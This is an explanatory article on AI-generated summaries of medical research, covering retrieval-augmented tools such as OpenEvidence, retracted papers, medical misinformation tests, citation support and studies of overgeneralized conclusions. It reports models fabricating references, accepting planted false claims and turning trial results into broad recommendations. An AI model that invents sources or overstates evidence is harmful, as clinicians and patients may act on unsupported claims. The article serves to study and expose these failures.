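# AI-generated summaries of medical research in patient care: how they mislead and why they need checking

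## What the summaries are and who uses them

An AI-generated summary of medical research is a short account of what published studies found, written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write in ordinary language. Clinicians and patients read these summaries to learn what a treatment does, often without opening the studies. A summary may condense a single paper or draw on a dozen to answer a question, such as whether a drug is safe in kidney disease. These summaries save a great deal of time, and many are accurate. But error rates vary widely with the tool and the task, and a reader who sees only the summary can't easily spot the errors.

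### How medical evidence builds up

Most claims about treatments rest on trials. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group and record what happens to both groups over time. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment, so the treatment is the most likely explanation for any difference in outcomes. But a single trial covers only certain patients, doses and lengths of time, and in a small trial, a difference can arise by chance.

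A systematic review gathers all the research on one question by a stated method, appraises it and draws a conclusion. If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers also combine their results into a weighted average, which is called a meta-analysis. Guidelines build on these reviews. A panel, usually convened by a specialist society or a public body, weighs the benefits against harms, costs and patients' usual preferences, then recommends a course of action. Each step adds judgment but also delay, and a guideline can be years behind the newest trial.

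Reviewers and panels also rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how far the evidence for a finding can be trusted, from very low to high. They usually use a scheme called GRADE, in which randomized trials start at high and observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment, start at low. Assessors lower the grade if the studies have flaws in their conduct or conflicting results, cover different patients from the ones in question, or contain too little data, or if less favorable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for a very large effect, among other reasons. Certainty is separate from the size of the effect, so good trials can show with high certainty that a drug does almost nothing.

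In July 2026, the company OpenEvidence added a feature to its question-answering tool for clinicians. Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the feature uses the GRADE framework to rate medical literature while the clinician waits. GRADE applies to a whole body of evidence on one outcome, so a grade for one source is useful but narrower than a panel's verdict on everything known about that outcome.

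### Three ways to state a benefit

Suppose that a share *p₀* of untreated patients has a heart attack within five years, and a share *p₁* of treated patients. Three figures describe the difference:

- absolute risk reduction = *p₀* − *p₁*, in percentage points
- relative risk reduction = (*p₀* − *p₁*) / *p₀*, the same difference as a share of the untreated people's risk
- number needed to treat = 1 / (*p₀* − *p₁*), the number of people who must take the treatment for five years for one of them to avoid a heart attack

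An invented drug that cuts risk by a quarter shows how far the three can drift apart:

| Patients | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 25% | 20 |
| Low risk | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 25% | 200 |

The claim "cuts heart attacks by 25%" is true in both rows, but it is nearly useless to someone in the second, where 199 of every 200 people who take the drug risk side effects without being spared a heart attack. A summary that gives only the relative figure can therefore match its source word for word and still badly mislead the reader about what the drug would do.

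### What an LLM does when it summarizes

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the instruction and the paper into numbers and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(*wₜ* | instruction, paper, *w₁* … *wₜ₋₁*), where *w₁* to *wₜ₋₁* are the tokens it has already written. It then adds a likely token to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so its summaries read like competent abstracts.

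That loop does not compare the finished sentence with the paper. If a trial found fewer heart attacks "in men over 65 with diabetes", a sentence that stops at "fewer heart attacks" is just as fluent and may be nearly as probable. Product makers can add a separate checking step, and newer models can draft and revise before they answer. Both help, but an LLM checks a summary with the same kind of calculation that is used to write one.

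### Retrieval-augmented generation in five steps

When a clinician asks an LLM a question without supplying documents, the model answers from patterns it learned in training. Its training data ends at a fixed date and includes both good and bad sources. Most clinical tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a collection of documents and then writes from what it finds. *Behind the Magic*, in the physicians' newsletter Sensible Medicine, describes this process as search, retrieval and synthesis. A more detailed breakdown has five steps. For example, a doctor might want to know whether a stent would prolong the life of a 70-year-old with stable angina, which is chest pain on exertion caused by narrowed heart arteries.

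1. Query. The software turns the doctor's sentence into something it can search with: keywords, synonyms, and often an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of the text.
2. Search. It compares the query with an index of documents and pulls out the nearest matches, perhaps a few hundred. The collection sets the limits here. OpenEvidence can search 35 million peer-reviewed pieces, according to EMARKETER, a market research firm, and has content agreements with *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*.
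3. Relevance filter. A second program scores each match against the question and keeps a handful. A high score means that a text is about stents and angina. It doesn't mean that the study was a good one, unless the developers have built quality into the score.
4. Summary of each paper. The LLM takes in the surviving texts, which may be abstracts or excerpts instead of whole articles, and writes out what each one found on the point.
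5. Synthesis. The LLM merges these findings into one answer and attaches citations to its sentences.

Some products combine the last two steps. In every product, an early mistake carries forward, because the LLM can't use a trial in step five that the filter dropped in step three. For example, the COURAGE trial of 2007 found that adding stents to drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks in stable disease, and the later ISCHEMIA trial strengthened the evidence for this. Yet Sensible Medicine points out that in the years just after COURAGE, a search on stable angina would have brought up more papers for stenting than against it.

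These summaries look like small systematic reviews but lack the methods that define one, since nobody fixed the method in advance, tried to find every study or assessed each for bias. The "synthesis" is usually prose with no pooled calculation. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenEvidence as a retrieval-augmented tool. The company says OpenEvidence does not hallucinate; a hallucination is a statement by a model that no source supports. Retrieval gives good reason to expect that the cited papers exist, but weaker reason to expect that the sentence citing them represents them fairly.

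### Three products, and a fourth that only looks similar

The simplest kind of AI-generated summary covers a single paper. Anyone with access to the paper can compare the summary with it.

An answer drawn from many papers is harder to check. The reader has to open several sources, and even if the answer matches all of them, the tool may have missed a better one. OpenEvidence and general chatbots with a search function produce answers of this kind. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that many hospitals now offer their physicians AI assistants built on general-purpose models.

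The plain-language version is for patients. An LLM rewrites a paper, or an existing summary, without the technical vocabulary. The result repeats any mistake in the source text, and simplifying can add new ones, for instance by changing "may slightly reduce" to "reduces". Patients are also the readers least likely to have the original or be able to judge it.

Summaries of patients' own records differ from summaries of research, although the same models write them and the same doctors read them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* quotes Joel Gordon, a family physician and chief medical information officer at UW Health, comparing the length of today's charts to *Moby Dick*. Emergency doctors have minutes to read one. Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* describes an application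 inside Stanford's record system that drafts explanations of a patient's laboratory, imaging and pathology results, which a physician can edit before sending. Such summaries draw on a private file about one person, with no population to generalize from and no certainty of evidence to report, so their error rates apply to research summaries only by analogy.

### Who uses them

Surveys give a rough idea of how common these summaries are. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 39% of physicians who use AI used it to summarize research or standards of care, compared with 30% for treatment plans and 28% for documenting visits. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, a professional network that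 sells its own AI tools, said they use AI daily, and that searching the literature is one of the growing uses.

Usage logs are better evidence than recollection, and the first large study of them appeared in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Monthly questions per active user rose from 18 to nearly 40, and physicians sent 63.5% of all questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were the heaviest users, with 44.5 questions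 per active month, compared with 37.1 for physicians.

Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows used it 1.84 times as much, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. Oncologists, internists and family doctors relied on it more than ophthalmologists, orthopedists or radiologists did.

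The researchers used an LLM to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose. Of physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, 14.1% drug information, and 13.9% diagnosis. Nearly half were therefore about what to give a patient or how to manage the case, where a wrong answer can directly affect care. However, Jeannot (2026) observes in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam-style questions, which leaves the reliability of the most common use largely unknown.

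Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, depending on the specialty. Emergency medicine had the highest share, surely partly because of how questions were labeled, since a question about a heart attack counts as cardiology even though emergency doctors treat heart attacks every day. But even in the specialties with the lowest shares, about one question in three came from someone who had less background for noticing a wrong answer and was therefore more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

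Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the platform. Those ties probably matter less for counts of users and questions than they would for claims about quality. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the answers or any effect on patients.

*JAMA* published an accompanying editorial, *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*, by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross. According to Jeannot, they warn that a citation does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the paper correctly or that the finding applies to the patient being treated. They also point to trainees' heavy use of these tools, and leave open whether ready-made syntheses strengthen learning or cut short the effort that develops clinical reasoning.

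There is no comparable study of patients' use of these summaries. One in four US adults had used AI tools for health advice, according to a late 2025 West Health–Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, reported by the clinical reference publisher epocrates. That figure covers all health questions, so the share who read research summaries is presumably much smaller.

### Reading aid or basis for a decision

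Verification means checking that a summary's claims match their sources and apply to the patient before acting on them. A librarian, a student or, to some extent, another program can compare the claims with the sources, but only someone who knows the patient can judge how well the results of a trial in 60-year-olds apply to a frail woman of 88.

A reading aid is a summary used to find, choose or understand papers, not to make decisions about care. The label depends on how the reader uses the text, so the same summary can be a reading aid at first and later the basis for a prescription. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he regards OpenEvidence as reference material and uses it for simple lookups such as a drug dose. An error in such a lookup could directly affect the patient's treatment. A doctor's use of the tool can also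 change. The New York Times described a doctor named Long who at first asked OpenEvidence factual questions and now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

Checking every answer is impractical. If each check took ten minutes, a physician with 37 questions a month would spend more than six hours on them, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the tool. The practical question is which uses of a summary require checking, who should do it, and how much is enough.

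## Which papers a summary uses and whether its citations hold

When an LLM answers a question from many papers, a search first selects which studies it receives. That selection can make the answer wrong, and the answer doesn't show that any studies were left out.

### How the search narrows the evidence

The papers a summary uses depend first on how the question is worded. A doctor who searches for "benefits of low-dose aspirin" gets different papers from a colleague who searches for "bleeding on low-dose aspirin". Each may then read a summary that describes its papers accurately, even though the selection is one-sided.

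Ranking comes next. Many search programs score texts by the words they share with the query, often with a formula called BM25. For a query made up of the words *q₁* … *qₙ* and a document *D*:

score(*D*) = Σ IDF(*qᵢ*) × *f*(*qᵢ*)(*k* + 1) / [*f*(*qᵢ*) + *k*(1 − *b* + *b*|*D*|/*L*)]

Here *f*(*qᵢ*) is the number of times the query word *qᵢ* occurs in the document, and IDF(*qᵢ*) is a weight that is larger for words that few documents contain. |*D*| is the document's length, *L* is the average length in the collection, and developers choose the constants *k* and *b*. A short text that repeats the query's rare words scores high. The formula doesn't include the trial's size or the direction of its result. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they measure only closeness in meaning.

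Developers can add other signals, but these have side effects. Counting citations favors older papers, since a trial published last month has none. Favoring famous journals screens out some poor work, but also small studies in minor journals, where disappointing results may end up. Lotan and colleagues found that most of the references OpenEvidence returned were recent and high-impact. This suggests that it doesn't generally favor old papers, though a particular answer could still miss the newest trial.

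The software then shortens the list. Suppose 40 trials address a question and ten of them found no benefit. If the software kept five trials at random, the chance that it would keep none of those ten would be (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 22%. More than one answer in five would then make the evidence look unanimous, even with no bias in the ranking. Real rankings aren't random, so the actual chance can be higher or lower.

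Paywalls also keep papers out of summaries. Chatbots draw their science from papers that are free to read, which make up only 30% to 50% of published research, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report on an audit of five chatbots. Licensing agreements such as OpenEvidence's give tools access to some of the rest. Without a license, a tool often has only the abstract, which publishers usually make free.

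An abstract is a few hundred words long and mostly covers the main result. The full report of a drug trial may list dozens of side effects, as well as how many patients dropped out and why, while the abstract may say only that patients tolerated the drug well. An LLM that receives just the abstract can summarize it accurately and still leave out a harm that would have changed a doctor's mind. The reader can't easily tell whether the LLM received the whole article or only the abstract, because the citation usually looks the same.

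Tools that search the open web have a different problem, because much of what they find isn't research. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* looked at 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about 30 dietary supplements and six diseases. It classed 72.7% of the 3,081 links in those answers as unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. The "verified" remainder included manufacturers' websites, news and Wikipedia, so an even smaller share led to studies. Supplements are probably a hard case, since shops and enthusiasts write about them far more than researchers do.

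### Retracted papers and old guidance

A journal retracts a paper when serious errors or misconduct are discovered after publication. But copies stay online, other articles keep citing it, and an LLM may have learned its conclusions in training.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. The first two questions used keywords to ask for an overview of the paper's topic and relevant articles on it. The third gave the paper's title and author and asked for a summary, and the last two asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why. A tool passed on a paper only if it answered all five questions correctly.

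| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research ranked lowest. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own fixed databases, which fall behind PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. They analyzed OpenEvidence separately because it returned data for only some of the papers. It did well in topic overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted papers.

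The right-hand column probably makes the tools look slightly better than they are. A retracted paper that never came up counted as a success, even if the software had failed to find it. But the scoring was also strict in one way, because an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if it didn't mention a retraction. The 15 papers also differ in how much damage they could do. They include Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which helped start the scare over vaccines and autism, but also a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet that was republished in 2018 with a corrected analysis and much the same result. With so few papers, differences of one or two between tools mean little. The subscription versions and newer models may do better.

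In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on a larger set of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that …?", so naming the paper was correct, and the test was whether the model also mentioned the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and left out the retraction in more than a third of those. Grok 3 left it out in more than half. DeepSeek almost never found the paper and made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

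LLMs can't be relied on to remember which papers have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models had no web access, and every retraction was at least nine months older than their training cutoffs. They classed 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, often on the grounds that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. When they did class a paper as retracted, they usually gave wrong details.

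An LLM also can't make up for this by judging the paper itself. Thelwall also asked the three models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. Depending on the model and the journal, the answer was yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, which is too many to be useful as a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking each paper against Crossref and PubMed's retraction notices before the reader sees the LLM's answer. Ordinary software can do this, and it's hard to see why any medical product should go without it.

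Superseded guidance is harder to catch because nobody retracts it. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it made this an individual decision and advised people aged 60 and over not to start. The 2016 document is still a genuine publication by a respected body, and other papers have cited it for years. A search that ignores dates can return it alone, and the summary will then accurately repeat advice that the panel has dropped.

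### False claims in professional language

What happens when the text an LLM receives is simply untrue? The largest test appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, from Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. Its design, as *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* sets it out, used three kinds of material:

- real hospital discharge notes in which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation each
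- 140 health myths that physicians picked from more than 760 social media posts
- invented clinical scenarios, which two physicians checked for realism

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts the number of invented scenarios at 300. The material included no journal articles, so the results apply to research summaries only by analogy.

The researchers asked 20 models to identify false medical information in more than 3.4 million runs (the Mount Sinai announcement gives smaller totals, nine models and over a million prompts). They presented each case once in neutral wording and then with ten kinds of bad argument attached, such as "many people support this". Overall, the models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports rates of 46.1%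 for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media myths. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

Klang's explanation is that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its truth does. The gap between 46% and 9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the false claims themselves also differed. The myths included rectal garlic, which is absurd and which people have surely debunked online many times, while cold milk for a sore esophagus is something a nurse might suggest. The added arguments are a better test because they change the wording but keep the claim the same. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, while attributing the claim to a senior clinician raised it. So authority does seem to have an effect of its own, though a smaller one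 than the headline figures suggest.

Larger models accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Some models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

But the prompt in this study asked the models to look for false information, which clinicians usually don't ask for when they want a summary. *New Model, Old Risks* describes a test that added one made-up detail to otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-4o adopted or elaborated on the detail in 53% of runs, and the newer GPT-5 did so in 65%. Adding one prompt meant to prevent this lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so the model could apparently spot the falsehood but mostly didn't without that prompt.

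The best evidence on how AI tools handle fake papers comes from a hoax. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that it was made up. By April 2024 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the condition as real.

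This was a small demonstration on models that are now old. The test was also unfair in one way, because nobody else had written about bixonimania and a search for the name could find only the hoax. But some of the bad answers were given to users who had asked about discolored eyelids and never mentioned the name. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the hoax also fooled three researchers in India, who cited the preprints as genuine in a paper that the journal *Cureus* later retracted.

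Careless human authors, often using an LLM, are now another source of bad input for AI summaries. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* reports that an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers found 4,046 that matched no existing publication. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These papers are still rare, but some contain many invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a 2025 article on a urological operation in which 18 of the 30 references were invented, each attributed to real urologists.

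In September 2026 *Cureus* retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare because 25 of its 35 included studies matched no identifiable source. *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026) explains that all 25 were still labeled "[Placeholder]" in the published tables. The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the article instead. Until the retraction, a summary could have cited the review with a flawless reference, even though most of the evidence in it didn't exist.

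### Existence, description and support

A citation can fail in three ways. Suppose a summary cites a paper for the claim that stents prolong life in stable angina. The paper may not exist. It may exist, but with different authors or in a different journal from those given. Or the reference may be correct, but the paper may report a trial in people having a heart attack, in whom opening the artery quickly does save lives. Such a trial does not support the claim about stable angina.

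Tools that search before they write rarely cite papers that don't exist. Lotan and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standardized prompts in five specialties and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, also reports no fabricated citations, but it lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the platform's limitations.

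In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above senior trainees on a postgraduate orthopedic exam, but it fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. These bad references appeared with both right and wrong answers, so a correct answer did not indicate that its references were sound.

Measuring whether a source supports a claim takes more work, because somebody has to compare each sentence with its source. Support can also be partial. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* classes a source as partially supporting a claim if it supports only the broader topic or only some of the statements it is cited for. Most readers would accept such a citation because the paper is about the right disease.

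*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of whether cited sources support the statements in LLMs' answers. The researchers built a program called SourceCheckup that judges whether each source backs the statement it is cited for. They used it to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven LLMs' answers to 800 common medical questions, and doctors' independent assessments agreed with its results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

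Those last two figures imply that unsupported statements are concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement failed independently with a probability of 0.3, an answer with *n* statements would be fully supported with a probability of 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two statements and 17% for five. Slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported, and a typical medical answer surely makes more than two statements. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has more reason to doubt the others in the same answer.

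In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 the reports of 97 randomized trials and had them judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its conduct had distorted the result. The researchers then checked whether passages from the report backed each judgment and the reason given for it, and found support rates of 60% to 65%. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes these rates in a passage about answers that are wrong although every citation is correct, but the study didn't test citations.

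The check used a BM25 search to pick the five best-matching passages from the trial report, each about 1,400 characters long. GPT-5 then classed the judgment as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. A judgment could therefore fail because the search had missed the page with the evidence. GPT-5 also graded its own judgments along with those of the other two models, and it got the best score, 64.3%, by a small margin.

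The narrow spread is odd because GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model than GPT-5, and a good measure of support should separate them by more than five points. Part of the missing 35% to 40% probably comes from the measuring method, not the models. The study is more persuasive in showing that a model can reach the right verdict and still give a reason that nobody can trace to the paper. When Liang and colleagues reduced the judgments to either-or choices, the models agreed with the human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time.

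SourceCheckup found that about three in ten statements from GPT-4o with search were unsupported. This is therefore still the best estimate for a general chatbot with search, though GPT-4o is old by now and newer models may well cite better. The rate for OpenEvidence, the most used clinical tool, remains unknown even after the large reference study.

### Why a real reference can make things worse

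An invented reference is easy to expose because a reader who searches for the title finds nothing and becomes suspicious of the whole answer. When a wrong sentence cites a real paper, the same search finds the paper, so it doesn't alert the reader to the error.

The loss can be put as a ratio:

*R* = P(paper exists | sentence supported) / P(paper exists | sentence unsupported)

Finding the cited paper multiplies by *R* the odds that it supports the sentence. Suppose that a chatbot invents the paper behind half of its unsupported sentences and never behind its supported ones. Then *R* = 1 / 0.5 = 2, so finding the paper doubles the odds. If a tool never invents papers, *R* = 1, and finding the paper doesn't change the odds. Such a tool is better, but the quickest check no longer helps readers judge whether a sentence is supported, and those who learned that check on older chatbots may not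 have noticed.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians said that checking references gave them a sense of security. One preferred the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources. The physicians described checking how reliable a source was and what methods it used. Those checks are sensible, but a doctor can do both and still approve a citation to an excellent trial whose findings don't support the sentence that cites it.

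*When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that citations can "simulate traceability" by making a summary look as if readers could trace it back to the evidence, whether or not they can. Many readers lack the time, the language or the background to check the sources. Some also lack access, because a tool with a publisher's license can draw on a full article that its reader can't open. A long list of sources adds to the effect. The 4,979 references in the OpenEvidence study average about 33 per prompt, which looks thorough but is more than any clinician will read between patients. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians spot a wrong synthesis when every citation is accurate.

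## How a single study's findings get changed

Even when an LLM has the full text of the right paper, its summary can leave out a limitation or side effect, get a number wrong, or state the result more broadly or firmly than the researchers did. A hypothetical trial shows how much these changes can matter to a patient.

### One trial and two summaries

Researchers randomly assign 20,000 people over 65 to a new drug or a placebo and follow them for three years. In the placebo group 4% have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 3% in the drug group. The relative risk reduction is 25%, the absolute reduction is 1 percentage point, and the number needed to treat is 100. Serious bleeding occurs in 1% of the placebo group and 1.5% of the drug group, which is one extra case for every 200 people who take the drug.

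A summary with high faithfulness, meaning close agreement with its source, might read:

> In a trial of 20,000 people over 65, 3% of those who took the drug for three years had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 4% on placebo. About 100 people had to take it for one to avoid a heart attack or stroke, and there was one additional serious bleed for every 200 people who took it. The trial did not include younger people.

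A distorted summary is shorter and easier to remember:

> The drug reduces heart attacks and strokes by 25%. It is well tolerated, and doctors should consider it for prevention.

The summary gets the 25% right but omits the age limit, the three-year period, the placebo and the bleeding. It also presents the result of one trial as a general fact, in the present tense, and adds a recommendation that the researchers never made.

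Now suppose that a doctor reads the second summary and thinks of a 50-year-old patient whose three-year risk is 1%. If the relative effect holds at that age, the drug lowers the risk to 0.75%. The absolute reduction is then 0.25 points and the number needed to treat is 1 / 0.0025 = 400. The trial can't show whether the relative effect does hold, because it enrolled nobody that young. If the extra bleeding also stays the same, the drug looks much worse for this patient:

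| 400 people who take the drug for three years | Events expected without it | Events with it | Events avoided | Extra serious bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in the trial (4% risk) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Like the 50-year-old (1% risk) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the trial's population the drug prevents two events for each bleed it causes, but in people like the 50-year-old it causes two bleeds for each event it prevents. For them, the balance could be better than that ratio suggests, since younger people usually bleed less and a stroke is often worse than a bleed. But a doctor who has only the second summary doesn't know that the drug's benefit needs to be weighed against the risk of bleeding.

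### How often LLMs broaden a claim

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals. The other 600 summarized 100 full articles reporting clinical studies.

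Two coders looked for three kinds of broad claim in each text's conclusions:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without a number or limit, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation to act

A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one such claim. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it contained such a claim and the original didn't. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from LLMs, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

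The results for the 100 medical abstracts are the most relevant here. The table gives the share of texts with a generalized conclusion, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a prompt that also told the LLM not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means there was no such test.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
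| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The study's headline figure is the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the 20% of originals that already had one. For the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, this difference was between 26% and 73%, depending on the model and the prompt. The most common change was from a claim about a specific group to a generic claim.

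Newer models often did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share was twice that of the originals, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. If the prompt produced longer summaries, that could also explain the result, because one broad sentence is enough for a summary to count as generalized, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

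Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLMs' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLMs' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude, the family that had done best on abstracts.

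The odds ratio of 4.85 means that LLMs broadened claims more often than experts did, but less than 4.85 times as often. Odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the frequency, and they climb steeply as *p* approaches 1. LLaMA 3.3, for instance, had an odds ratio of 39 compared with the original abstracts, but the share of generalized conclusions rose from 20% to about 90%, or four and a half times.

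### Is a broader claim always an error?

A summary has to leave things out, so a difference from the source isn't automatically a fault. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a newsletter essay about the study, Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. He regards abstracts as the most cautious part of a paper. Readers expect a summary to interpret a little, as a paper's discussion section does, but the study's coding treated any such interpretation as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee also acknowledge that nobody judged whether the broader claims were justified.

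The nine randomly chosen before-and-after examples in their paper support part of this objection. One abstract reported that shedding of a herpes virus "was frequent" after a first infection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "is common". Another reported that weight-loss surgery was associated with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". Neither change seems likely to hurt anyone.

Two of the nine are more serious. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which presents a correlation as a cause. The other study tested a procedure that reroutes blood through the leg veins of patients who might otherwise lose a limb. According to the abstract, the procedure was safe and doctors could carry it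 out successfully. DeepSeek wrote that it was "safe and effective", with "significant benefits" in saving limbs. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients did better than they would have without the procedure.

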